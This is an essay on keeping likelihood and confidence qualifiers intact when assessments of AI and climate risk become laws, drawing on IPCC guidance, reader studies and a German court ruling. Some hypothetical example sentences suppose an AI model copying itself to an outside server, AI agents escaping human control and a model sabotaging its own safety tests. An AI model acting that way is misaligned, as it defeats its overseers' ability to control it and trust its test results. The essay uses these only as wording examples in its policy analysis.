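# Keeping scientific uncertainty about AI risk intact in binding rules

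## What it means for uncertainty to survive in a rule

Governments that regulate a risky technology usually start from an assessment, a report in which appointed experts judge the research for decision-makers. The experts usually attach qualifiers to their findings, words or numbers that show how probable a finding is or how well the evidence supports it. Laws, codes of practice and thresholds (values or conditions that trigger a duty) mostly omit these qualifiers and specify only what somebody must do and when. Climate science has a long record of this mismatch because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has spent decades working out how to express uncertainty. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem with far less experience.

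Scientists might conclude that an AI model "very likely gives novices useful help with a dangerous task (medium confidence)". Such a sentence takes a lot of judgement to write, even before lawyers see it, as a real trial of the question shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not significant, and it slightly favoured the group without AI. Because so few people finished, this was a weak test,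 so the team afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit at all. Either "no significant difference" or "probably some help" would be an accurate summary of this trial.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on biology problems solved at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

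Assessors have to summarize this evidence in one sentence. The 85.5% alone does not qualify as "very likely", which starts at 90% on the IPCC's scale. The large effect on computer tasks could raise the finding to that level, and so could the release of better models since. But the large effect on computer tasks is hard to reconcile with the small effect on lab work, so the assessors keep their confidence at medium.

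Someone then writes the summary. They keep "very likely" because it reads well, but cut the bracketed "medium confidence", which looks like clutter, along with the detail about the missing classifiers. The drafters of a law need a condition that an official can check, so they write that a developer whose model gives novices useful help with a listed task must restrict access to the model. The rule doesn't mention probability, so the uncertainty returns as a dispute during enforcement. The developer's lawyers cite the four finishers against five, and the official cites the 85.5%. Everyone involved has done something defensible, but the statute doesn't specify how sure the official has to be.

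### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC distinguishes likelihood from confidence, though people often mean either when they say they are "sure". Likelihood is the probability that authors assign to an event or finding, based on statistics, model runs or expert judgement. Confidence is their judgement of how good and how consistent the evidence is. Each has its own calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which every uncertainty word has a published meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current version. Its likelihood scale is as follows.

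| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

Authors may add three finer terms where they need them: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

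The ranges are nested. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so an outcome with a probability of 99.5% is both "likely" and "virtually certain". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Where authors know enough to give a range such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give the numbers without the words. They also say that "about as likely as not" should not be used to express a lack of knowledge.

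Authors choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, by rating evidence and agreement. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. The ratings form a grid of nine cells, and the guidance tells authors how much they may claim in most of them. "Ratings only" means that authors print only the two ratings, such as "limited evidence, low agreement".

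| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No separate instruction | No separate instruction | Confidence or a probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Ratings only | No separate instruction | Confidence or a probability, if possible |

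Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no combination of the two has a fixed level. Two teams could both find medium evidence and medium agreement and describe their confidence differently.

Under the guidance, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "medium confidence" does not mean a fifty-fifty chance, although it sounds like it. Confidence in this sense also differs from statistical confidence, which is a property of an interval around an estimate. A finding can have a probability of 95% on a flimsy basis, or of 50% on an excellent one, as with a fair coin.

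The invented finding above doesn't strictly follow the guidance, which says authors should assign a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high, and need not then state that confidence. In practice, authors also give likelihoods with lower confidence levels. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes the IPCC's 2013 estimate that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is "very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)". Dethier argues that, at face value, the confidence judgement applies to the probability claim itself. On that reading, the authors in the AI example put the chance at 90% or more and consider the evidence for that number middling.

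The numbers behind the likelihood words don't all mean the same thing. Some come from classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value nine times in ten over the long run. Others come from Bayesian statistics, where a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some starting assumptions. Dethier shows that the IPCC combined the two. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, it took the narrowest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered the intervals from three studies, some classical and some Bayesian, and called that range, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely". The laboratory trial also mixes the two. An official could easily misread its classical P-value of 0.759 for finishing the sequence as a 76% chance that the models are useless.

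### Where the scheme came from

Early IPCC authors had no common vocabulary for uncertainty, so different chapters used words like "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" differently. Moss and Schneider (2000), in *Uncertainties in the IPCC TAR*, proposed the first general remedy, for the panel's Third Assessment Report. They argued that scientists should give numerical probabilities because otherwise readers who know the subject less well, such as an economist who needs a number for a model, will guess at what the scientists meant. They asked author teams for a "traceable account", a written record of how they reached each estimate. They also warned against statements too vague to be wrong. Anyone can hold with medium confidence that "warming could alter biodiversity", since it gives neither the amount of warming nor the direction of the change. "Useful help" is vague in the same way, since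 it doesn't specify whether a 1.4-fold gain counts as useful.

For its Fourth Assessment Report in 2007, the IPCC offered three scales for expressing uncertainty, which its working groups used differently. Each confidence level then stood for a probability of being correct, such as at least nine in ten for "very high" and about five in ten for "medium". *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, criticized some of the results, including a "high confidence" claim that rain-fed harvests in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The claim rested on a small number of unpublished studies, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to refute.

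The reviewers also doubted that anyone needs two scales. They wrote that one can have very high confidence that a double six with fair dice is extremely unlikely, but asked why one wouldn't just say that it is extremely unlikely. The example is somewhat unfair. We know everything relevant about fair dice, so confidence is almost bound to be very high, and stating it seems redundant. With the laboratory trial, a sensible reader who hears "85.5%" will next ask how far to trust the model that produced it.

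The IPCC's own team met in July 2010, a few weeks before the review came out, and finished its guidance note that November. The main change, recorded in the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), was to remove the numbers from the confidence levels while keeping their names. A legislator will therefore find "medium confidence" in both the 2007 and 2013 reports, but with different meanings. The Sixth Assessment Report used the same note, according to O'Reilly (2022) in *Uncertainty*. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, pointed out that the IPCC had not changed the note for a decade, despite complaints that authors apply it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear.

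### Chance and ignorance

The qualifiers reflect two different reasons for being unsure. Suppose a ferry has sailed the same route for thirty years, and fog has stopped one crossing in ten. A new ferry opens next week on a route nobody has sailed, and its captain's best guess is also one in ten. The estimated chance of cancellation on any one day is the same for both, but another year of records would barely change the old ferry's figure and could change the new ferry's to one in three or one in fifty. The new captain's doubt about the rate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can shrink as records accumulate. Even with a well-known rate, whether fog stops a particular crossing would still be subject to chance variation.

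The IPCC's *Working Group II* (2001) includes both sorts in its list of sources of uncertainty, which names random sampling error and errors in the structure of a model. The laboratory trial has plenty of each. With another 153 volunteers, luck alone might have changed the four finishers and five finishers to seven and three. We also do not know whether volunteers who were mostly undergraduates can stand in for a determined attacker, or whether the models of mid-2025 can stand in for those of today. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 does not cover this ignorance, which Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate.

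The difference affects which provisions a rule needs. Legislators can respond to ignorance by requiring more tests or setting a date on which they must review the rule. They can allow for chance error in a single measurement by building a margin into the limit or requiring a repeat test.

### Two meanings of "intact"

Keeping scientific uncertainty intact in a rule can mean two things. The uncertainty is intact in wording if the rule's text repeats the scientific qualifier. It is intact in substance if the rule's content depends on that qualifier, so that stronger or weaker evidence would have produced a different rule.

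Suppose a statute reads: "Whereas AI models very likely give novices useful help with dangerous tasks (medium confidence), every developer shall file a safety report by 31 March." The wording preserves the uncertainty, but the uncertainty has no effect on the rule. If the underlying assessment had used "unlikely" or "virtually certain" instead, the drafters would have copied that in and left the reporting requirement unchanged.

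Suppose experts think the danger begins when a model doubles a novice's success rate, but legislators set the threshold at 1.3 times because trials of this kind are small and their estimates are imprecise. The gap between 1.3 and 2 is a safety margin between the level thought dangerous and the level at which a duty begins. A model with a measured gain of 1.4, like the one in the trial of Hong and colleagues, falls under the duty. It would not if the threshold were 2, even though the trial's interval extends to 2.62. If the trials had been ten times larger, the same legislators might have chosen 1.8. The threshold therefore reflects the uncertainty, but readers could not tell this from the statute, which contains only one number and doesn't mention likelihood or confidence.

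A drawback of margins is that one negotiated between ministries looks exactly like one based on the width of an uncertainty interval. Telling them apart requires the drafting record, something like the traceable account that IPCC authors have to write. Even with that record, it is hard to be sure what a legislature would have done with different evidence. A margin can also become outdated. If a margin of 1.3 suited the evidence of one year, it stays at 1.3 as the evidence changes, unless somebody has a duty to revisit it.

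A qualifier in a preamble can guide a court that has to interpret the rule and show later amenders which finding to check. In the wrong place, though, it does harm. Suppose the drafters move "very likely" into the trigger, so that a developer must restrict access if its model "very likely" helps novices. The phrase, which originally described the evidence for a general finding, then becomes a standard of proof that the official must meet for each model. A model with an 85.5% probability of helping novices would fall short of the 90% threshold and escape the restriction. A developer could even avoid the restriction by running small trials, since limited data seldom push the probability of a benefit very high.

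The repeated qualifier can do so little because of the shape of most duties. A developer must restrict access or need not; nobody can restrict access at 90% strength with medium confidence. Write *p* for the probability that a model is dangerous and *t* for the level at which the duty begins. The duty *D* is then a step:

*D*(*p*) = 0 if *p* < *t*, and *D*(*p*) = 1 if *p* ≥ *t*.

With the threshold *t* at 0.7, probabilities of 0.71 and 0.99 lead to the same obligation. Uncertainty can still affect the substantive choices drafters make beforehand: where *t* lies, which tests count as evidence, who has to prove the point, how heavy the duty is and when it lapses. How likelihood and confidence should combine in setting *t* depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Duties that come in degrees, such as an obligation to test more often as the estimated risk rises, can pass on more of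 the uncertainty to the people who must comply than a yes-or-no duty can.

### Dropped, misread, inflated

A qualifier can fail to reach a rule in three ways, and the invented finding could suffer any of them.

Uncertainty can drop out when findings are summarized. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers accepted that condensing a massive report into a short summary necessarily loses nuances and caveats. Omitting a caveat is sometimes acceptable, and Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming. An omission does harm when the missing words would have changed the rule. Legislators who never see "medium confidence" have no reason to order further trials or set a review date, and may write a permanent rule on provisional evidence. Lost uncertainty can also prevent a rule, as when "no significant difference" in a small trial turns into "the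 models don't help".

People can also misread a confidence rating. An official who reads "medium confidence" as 50% might multiply it by 90% for "very likely", get 45%, and report that the danger is about as likely as not. That result is meaningless because the confidence rating is not a probability. The mistake is understandable, since the IPCC itself defined medium confidence as about five chances in ten until 2010. Experiments have found that people also interpret the likelihood words very differently, even with the scale in front of them.

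People can also treat the qualifier as a reason not to act. O'Reilly describes climate contrarians who take any admission of uncertainty as proof that action must wait until knowledge is complete, and a subtler version of this in the IPCC's own approval meetings. In 2021 the Saudi Arabian delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and repeatedly pressed for calibrated or quantified language, which O'Reilly says slowed the proceedings and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Someone who responds to the AI finding's "medium confidence" by saying the science isn't settled is making the same move.

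Weak evidence can justify a lighter duty, or a few months' wait for a trial that is about to finish. Someone who objects on these grounds can name a result that would change their mind, such as a trial of a thousand people whose confidence interval lies entirely above 1. Someone who treats 60% and 99% alike as "not certain" cannot name such a result, and pays as little attention to the qualifier as the drafters who put it in a preamble.

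## How readers understand probability words

The IPCC's scale defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but the definition helps only if readers apply it. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with sentences from IPCC reports, and have found three separate mistakes. Readers assign the wrong probabilities to the terms, confuse how probable something is with how good the evidence is, and read advice into words meant only to express a probability. Fixing one mistake can leave the other two in place.

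### Getting the number wrong

Suppose AI assessors write that it is "very unlikely" that a model can copy itself to an outside server. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less, but many readers would take it to mean about one in three.

That figure comes from *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), a study of 223 volunteers recruited at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The rest saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence,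 either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one inside it.

| Term | Official range | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, the median reader put both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at 33%. The median for "very likely" was a reasonable 86%, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. Readers consistently erred towards 50%. This is partly arithmetic, because a range that starts at zero leaves room for error only upwards. But careless use of the slider can hardly explain a median of 33% for a term whose range ends at 10%.

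Access to the table helped little. Budescu and colleagues checked whether each volunteer's whole range, from lowest to highest value, fell inside the official one. For "very likely", it did for 3% of people without the table and 6% of people with it. This test is strict, because an answer of "85 to 95%" fails it. Judged by best estimates alone, 53% of readings fell outside the official range when the sentences had no numbers, and 41% when they did. Printing the numbers therefore helped, but the median for "very unlikely" stayed at 17% even with the correct range in the sentence.

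Hard-to-read sentences probably don't explain the result. To balance the terms, the researchers had rewritten four of the sentences, and some became confusing double negatives, such as one saying it is very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. However, the answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

The same group later ran the test in 24 countries, collecting almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One condition followed the IPCC's practice of using words in the text with a table to consult, and the other put the numerical range beside each word. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the range appeared beside the word, people's interpretations were closer to the guidelines, they distinguished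 the terms better, and the meanings were more similar across languages, which matters for any assessment that governments will read in translation.

Budescu also thinks the IPCC chose the wrong boundaries. He and other colleagues asked Americans what the words mean in daily use, derived new boundaries from the answers, and tested them on the British and Australian responses. About 40% of readings fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommends always printing the range and redrawing the scale so that its categories match ordinary usage and don't overlap.

 

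Printing the range takes little effort and is hard to object to. The drawback of redrawing the boundaries is that "very likely" would then mean different things in successive reports, as "medium confidence" already does. The 40% is still a minority.

Narrower ranges also help readers. The 2009 volunteers who saw a band of five or ten percentage points gave ranges that fell inside the official limits 39% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the IPCC's wider band. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors who can give a narrower range than the table's should print it, as in "likely (80–90%)".

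Studies disagree on whether people's prior views affect how they read probability words. The 2009 study found no consistent link between people's readings and their attitudes to climate change. In later and larger surveys, Budescu's group found that people who believe more strongly in climate change give higher probabilities to the same sentence about it. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, studied 196 American online workers and 198 British students and found that belief in climate change, environmental attitudes and distrust of the science did not predict how they read the words. If the effect is real, it is probably modest, and it may appear only in samples with more committed sceptics. None of these studies used sentences about AI, where opinions may be less settled.

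### Confusing probability with evidence

If assessors write "A novice could use this model to make a dangerous pathogen (low confidence)," they mean that the evidence is limited. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "low probability" will conclude that the danger is unlikely.

Even people who write IPCC reports let the stated confidence level affect how they interpret likelihood terms. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the panel's sixth round of reports. Of these, 346 opened the survey in 2018, though many skipped questions. The experts gave probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with "high confidence" and with "medium confidence", once with the phrases alone and once with them in an IPCC sentence.

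When "likely" appeared with "high confidence", 50% of the ranges readers gave for it fell within the official range, compared with only 18% when it appeared with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the shares were 42% and 20%. The lower confidence level made readers' ranges wider and moved both ends towards 50%. The official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level, so these answers count as mistakes under the guidance.

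The mistakes are understandable. On Dethier's reading of the two scales, someone with only medium confidence that a probability is at least 66% has some reason to think it might be 55%. Kause and colleagues also note that some authors have described the scales in interviews as interchangeable. In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they always or very frequently follow the guidance, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. An AI assessment would probably draw mostly on the last two groups.

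Readers also make the opposite mistake of treating a probability word as information about the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist calls a temperature rise of 3°C "unlikely" or says there is "a small possibility" of it. Participants took both phrases to mean roughly 20%, but 48% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with the others in the discussion, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

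This is probably because people use negative words to contradict each other. In earlier research, speakers tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" after somebody else had said 50%, and "a chance" after somebody else had said 10%. "Unlikely" also makes people think of extreme outcomes. When participants saw a graph of sea-level projections, 60% completed an "unlikely" sentence with a value that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

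In another of the experiments, 802 people each read one version of an IPCC projection that warming will reach 3°C, and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". When the sentence instead said that warming was "likely" to stay below 3°C, the average was 40. The effect shrank or disappeared when a projection was higher than people expected, and in this experiment the wording did not change how worried they were. Still, assessors who call it "unlikely" that AI agents will escape human control by 2030 may leave readers thinking that experts are split, even if every expert puts the chance at 15%. Adding a range after "unlikely" might not fix this, since the experiment tested the range only without that word.

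### Hearing advice

"It is unlikely that the model will sabotage its own safety tests" and "There is a small probability that it will" could both describe a 15% chance, but the first suggests that the reader can move on, while the second sounds like a warning.

Juanchich and colleagues measured this difference in 2020 with a game. Fifty-five players from a university's volunteer pool acted as landslide experts and made 48 decisions each about whether to evacuate an area. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's negative wording and half used positive wording such as "a small probability". A correct evacuation earned 20 points and an unnecessary one cost 5. Staying cost nothing if the hillside held, and 50 points if it didn't. If *p* is the probability of a landslide, evacuating is the better choice when

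20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −50*p*,

which works out as *p* > 1/15, or about 6.7%. The game set the real chances at 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%, so players should have evacuated for everything except the 1% forecasts.

The players thought that the paired phrases meant similar probabilities, yet they evacuated less often when the wording was negative. With the IPCC's negative terms, 11% of decisions left people in the path of a landslide, compared with 6% for the positive terms. However, the positive terms also raised unnecessary evacuations from 17% to 31%. They gave better results overall under this scoring, but would have given worse ones if false alarms had carried the larger penalty.

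Printing a number cannot fully solve this problem, because the players already agreed on the number. The problem also means that two mistakes can work against each other, since a reader may overestimate the chance behind "very unlikely" but still do less about it than if the same chance were described in other words.

### Whether officials read differently

Most of these participants were members of the public, not the officials, legislators and judges who make and apply rules. When Budescu's international study came out in 2014, N. H. Ravindranath, a drafting author of an IPCC summary, saw no need for change. He told the news site SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection (Verma, Howgego and Padma). This is weak evidence, because people tend to assume that everyone else understands a probability word as they do.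 If one delegate read "likely" as 60% and another read it as 90%, neither would see anything to object to.

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Over half were negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. The researchers asked how much warming each person expected by 2100, then tested how they responded to forecasts from climate models. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but they moved further towards the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the statistical range. European business students with similar starting beliefs ended up closer to the forecasts, and the format made no difference to their responses.

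If only the students had been tested, format would have seemed not to matter, which is a reason for caution about any experiment run on a campus. The negotiators' resistance differs from misreading, because someone can understand a forecast and still not believe it.

Research on intelligence analysis is more encouraging about confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguished the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. Each separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and in a second experiment even inexperienced forecasters could tell them apart. People may therefore be able to separate confidence from probability if authors explain which kind of doubt they have. For example, "A trial that ends in March could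 change this estimate a lot" gives a minister a reason to wait that "medium confidence" does not.

Officials can also misjudge probabilities, however. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied about 2,000 national security officials. According to The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025), he analysed more than 60,000 of their assessments, from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials tended to be overconfident. This finding is about the probabilities officials estimate themselves, so it does not show how they would read somebody else's "very unlikely".

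None of these researchers tested judges or legislative drafters. Lawyers are used to looking up defined terms, which might help them. But the Illinois volunteers with the table could open the definitions with one click, and the experts in the survey by Kause and colleagues use the definitions when they write reports.

### Language models as readers

When an official uses a language model to summarize a scientific assessment, the resulting rule also depends on how the model interprets probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability words, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words as people do but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about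 51% and people at about 37%. Readers will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model does when it describes a fault as "unlikely".

Close agreement between the models' readings and people's would not be ideal either, because people's readings differ from the IPCC's definitions. The older studies also show that rephrasing a finding can change how safe something sounds. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100%. On those averages, "unlikely to be dangerous" sounds 15 percentage points safer than "likely to be safe". The models' readings add up to about 96%, so the rewording matters less for them.

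Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate query asked what number that word represents. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points on average, while a model that always answered 50 would be off by 25.

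Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models choose probability words in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates for events ranging from floods to allergic reactions. Each model had to pick one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when a model matched stronger words to higher values and used the whole vocabulary. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the researchers gave them the exact parameters.

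The uncertainty test was a little harsh. Models lost points for not using "completely uncertain", but even the vaguest simulated forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so there was little reason to use it. With variance as the measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

Newer models have since surpassed the ones in both studies, and neither team asked a model to summarize a whole report, a task in which it could also omit a qualifier. But the results suggest that a model given "likely (66–100%), low confidence" will handle the probability better than the confidence level. Officials who rely on model-written summaries should check the confidence levels against the original report.

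## How qualifiers are lost or exaggerated between an assessment and a law

Several groups edit a climate finding before a judge or a drafter reads it. Government delegates review the summary with the scientists, advisers turn global findings into national figures, and diplomats put parts of those findings into treaties and decisions. Most of these texts are public, so anyone can compare the versions and see where a qualifier changed.

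### Governments edit the summary

Scientists write the long chapters of each IPCC report, and member governments approve its short Summary for Policymakers line by line. In the summer of 2021, about 300 delegates spent 11 meeting days doing this online for the physical science report. They commented on each passage in plenary, and the scientists met separately to suggest new wording. Smaller groups worked on passages still in dispute before these returned to plenary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records what happened to the first headline.

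The draft stated that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg and several other countries wanted it to say that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the warming, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the change. The delegates settled on a sentence that includes "unequivocally" but names only the atmosphere, ocean and land, leaving out the ice and living things that are also part of the climate system. India still thought confidence differed between the three, but the session's co-chair replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed.

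The qualifier became stronger and the claim narrower in the same negotiation. IPCC scientists had offered to call the warming of the whole climate system unequivocal, so the narrowing was probably more a diplomatic compromise than a scientific correction. Delegates then questioned the word "overwhelmingly" in the summary's next paragraph and asked for a number. They agreed instead on "unequivocally", which sounds stronger and has no number on the IPCC's scale either.

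In *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly uses this session as a case study of delegates who turned the uncertainty guidance into a bargaining tool. The Saudi delegation wanted to keep the word "main" for a cause of warming, arguing that "dominant" is not calibrated language and that "more than 50%" means "likely" rather than "very likely". If the 50% was a share of the warming, as the dispute over "main" suggests, the delegation confused how much a cause explains with how probable the finding is. It can be very likely that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming. Even a mistaken argument can slow the session down, because the authors have to stop and answer it.

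German delegates instead asked why some findings needed a qualifier at all. One asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference. The qualifier was easy to defend because they had a specific reason for it.

Some findings never reach the delegates. Janzwood's interviews, which O'Reilly cites, suggest that authors foresee these disputes and leave contentious findings in the longer documents, which governments scrutinize less. Outsiders can't easily measure this loss because they see only the findings that remain. Authors may also leave something out because they disagree about it. In the 2007 report, they did not assess how rapid ice flow could add to sea-level rise, although they noted the omission. A city that builds levees for the middle of the remaining range will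 build them too low if the ice moves quickly.

### Are the summaries too cautious?

On average, the Summary for Policymakers in the IPCC's 2013 physical science report is worded about as confidently as the chapters behind it. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 qualifiers in the report and scored confidence from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high". The average in the Summary for Policymakers was 3.3, a little above "medium", and the averages in the technical summary and the chapters were similar. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The surest categories made up at most 8% of the qualifiers in any part of the report.

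Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this language remarkably conservative and suggest three causes. First, the IPCC asks its authors to report improbable but harmful outcomes, and lets them state settled facts without a qualifier. Second, the climate is complicated, so one well-established effect may have many less certain causes. For example, the 2013 summary stated as fact that the planet was taking up extra energy, but assigned high or very high confidence to only four of ten separate drivers. Third, scientists may become more cautious because contrarians keep attacking them, an effect known as "seepage".

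The count is more convincing than the conclusion drawn from it. The count leaves out statements of fact, so the IPCC's surest findings don't raise the average. Splitting one settled question into ten open ones also lowers the average, even if every rating is right. The evidence for seepage is the weakest, because the number of times authors wrote "medium" doesn't show why they chose it. Similar averages also don't show that each finding kept its qualifier from chapter to summary.

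Only 10 of the 19 boxed statements at the head of sections in the IPCC's 2013 summary contained a qualifier. This matters for law because busy readers are most likely to quote those statements. The IPCC has also made the opposite mistake. Its 2007 report said it was "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035, when the intended date was about three centuries away.

### Carbon budgets in a German court

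Some findings lose their qualifier when people convert them into another unit. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while staying below a given temperature. Such budgets are possible because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. Leaving out other gases, the budget is

*B*(*p*) = (*T*max − *T*now) / *k*(*p*),

where *T*max is the temperature limit, *T*now is the warming so far, and *k*(*p*) is a value for the warming per tonne that the true value has a probability *p* of not exceeding. Someone who wants a better chance of success has to assume more warming per tonne, which makes the budget smaller. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 580 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 420 for a 67% chance.

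Anyone who uses a carbon budget must choose a probability of staying within the temperature limit, and that choice substantially changes the size of the budget. Germany has about 1.1% of the world's population. If every person had an equal share, accepting a 50% chance instead of 67% would let Germany emit about 1.8 gigatonnes more carbon dioxide, or two and a half years of its emissions at the 2019 rate.

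Germany's Advisory Council on the Environment used the IPCC's figures to calculate a national carbon budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. It chose a limit of 1.75°C, a 67% chance of staying below it and equal shares per person. The 67% was the council's own choice, because the country's Climate Change Act of 2019 contains a temperature goal of well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C, but no probability of meeting it.

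Several groups, including children, complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that the Act allowed too many emissions. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) compares the emissions the Act permitted with the council's budget. Up to 2030, the Act permitted about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases, of which a little over 6 would be carbon dioxide. That would leave less than one gigatonne of the budget for all the years after 2030 combined, although the country would still be emitting almost half as much in 2030 as in 1990.

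But a 67% chance doesn't cover everything the scientists were unsure about. The court lists the further uncertainties that the IPCC had given for the global budget:

| Source of uncertainty | Possible change in the global budget (gigatonnes) |
|---|---|
| How the climate responds to emissions | 400 either way |
| How much warming has already happened | 250 either way |
| Future cuts in other greenhouse gases | 250 either way |
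| Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands | up to 100 less |

Germany's share of the first item alone would be about 4.4 gigatonnes either way, compared with a budget of 6.7 gigatonnes. If the true budget were at the low end, the Act would allow nearly three times too much carbon dioxide by 2030. If it were at the high end, Germany would have several more years to make the change.

The federal government considered the estimates too uncertain to support any conclusions. The court disagreed and trusted the IPCC's figures, partly because the panel states its remaining doubts openly and its authors decide whether governments' rewordings are correct. It also pointed out that the budget could just as well be smaller than the council thought, so the government could not assume that the uncertainty left extra room in the budget. Article 20a of the constitution, which protects the environment,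 requires legislators to take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" of possible serious or irreversible harm.

Even so, the judges did not strike down the 2030 target. They found the budget too uncertain to use as an exact benchmark, and by the council's figures, the emissions allowed under the Act would nearly use up the budget by 2030 but not exceed it.

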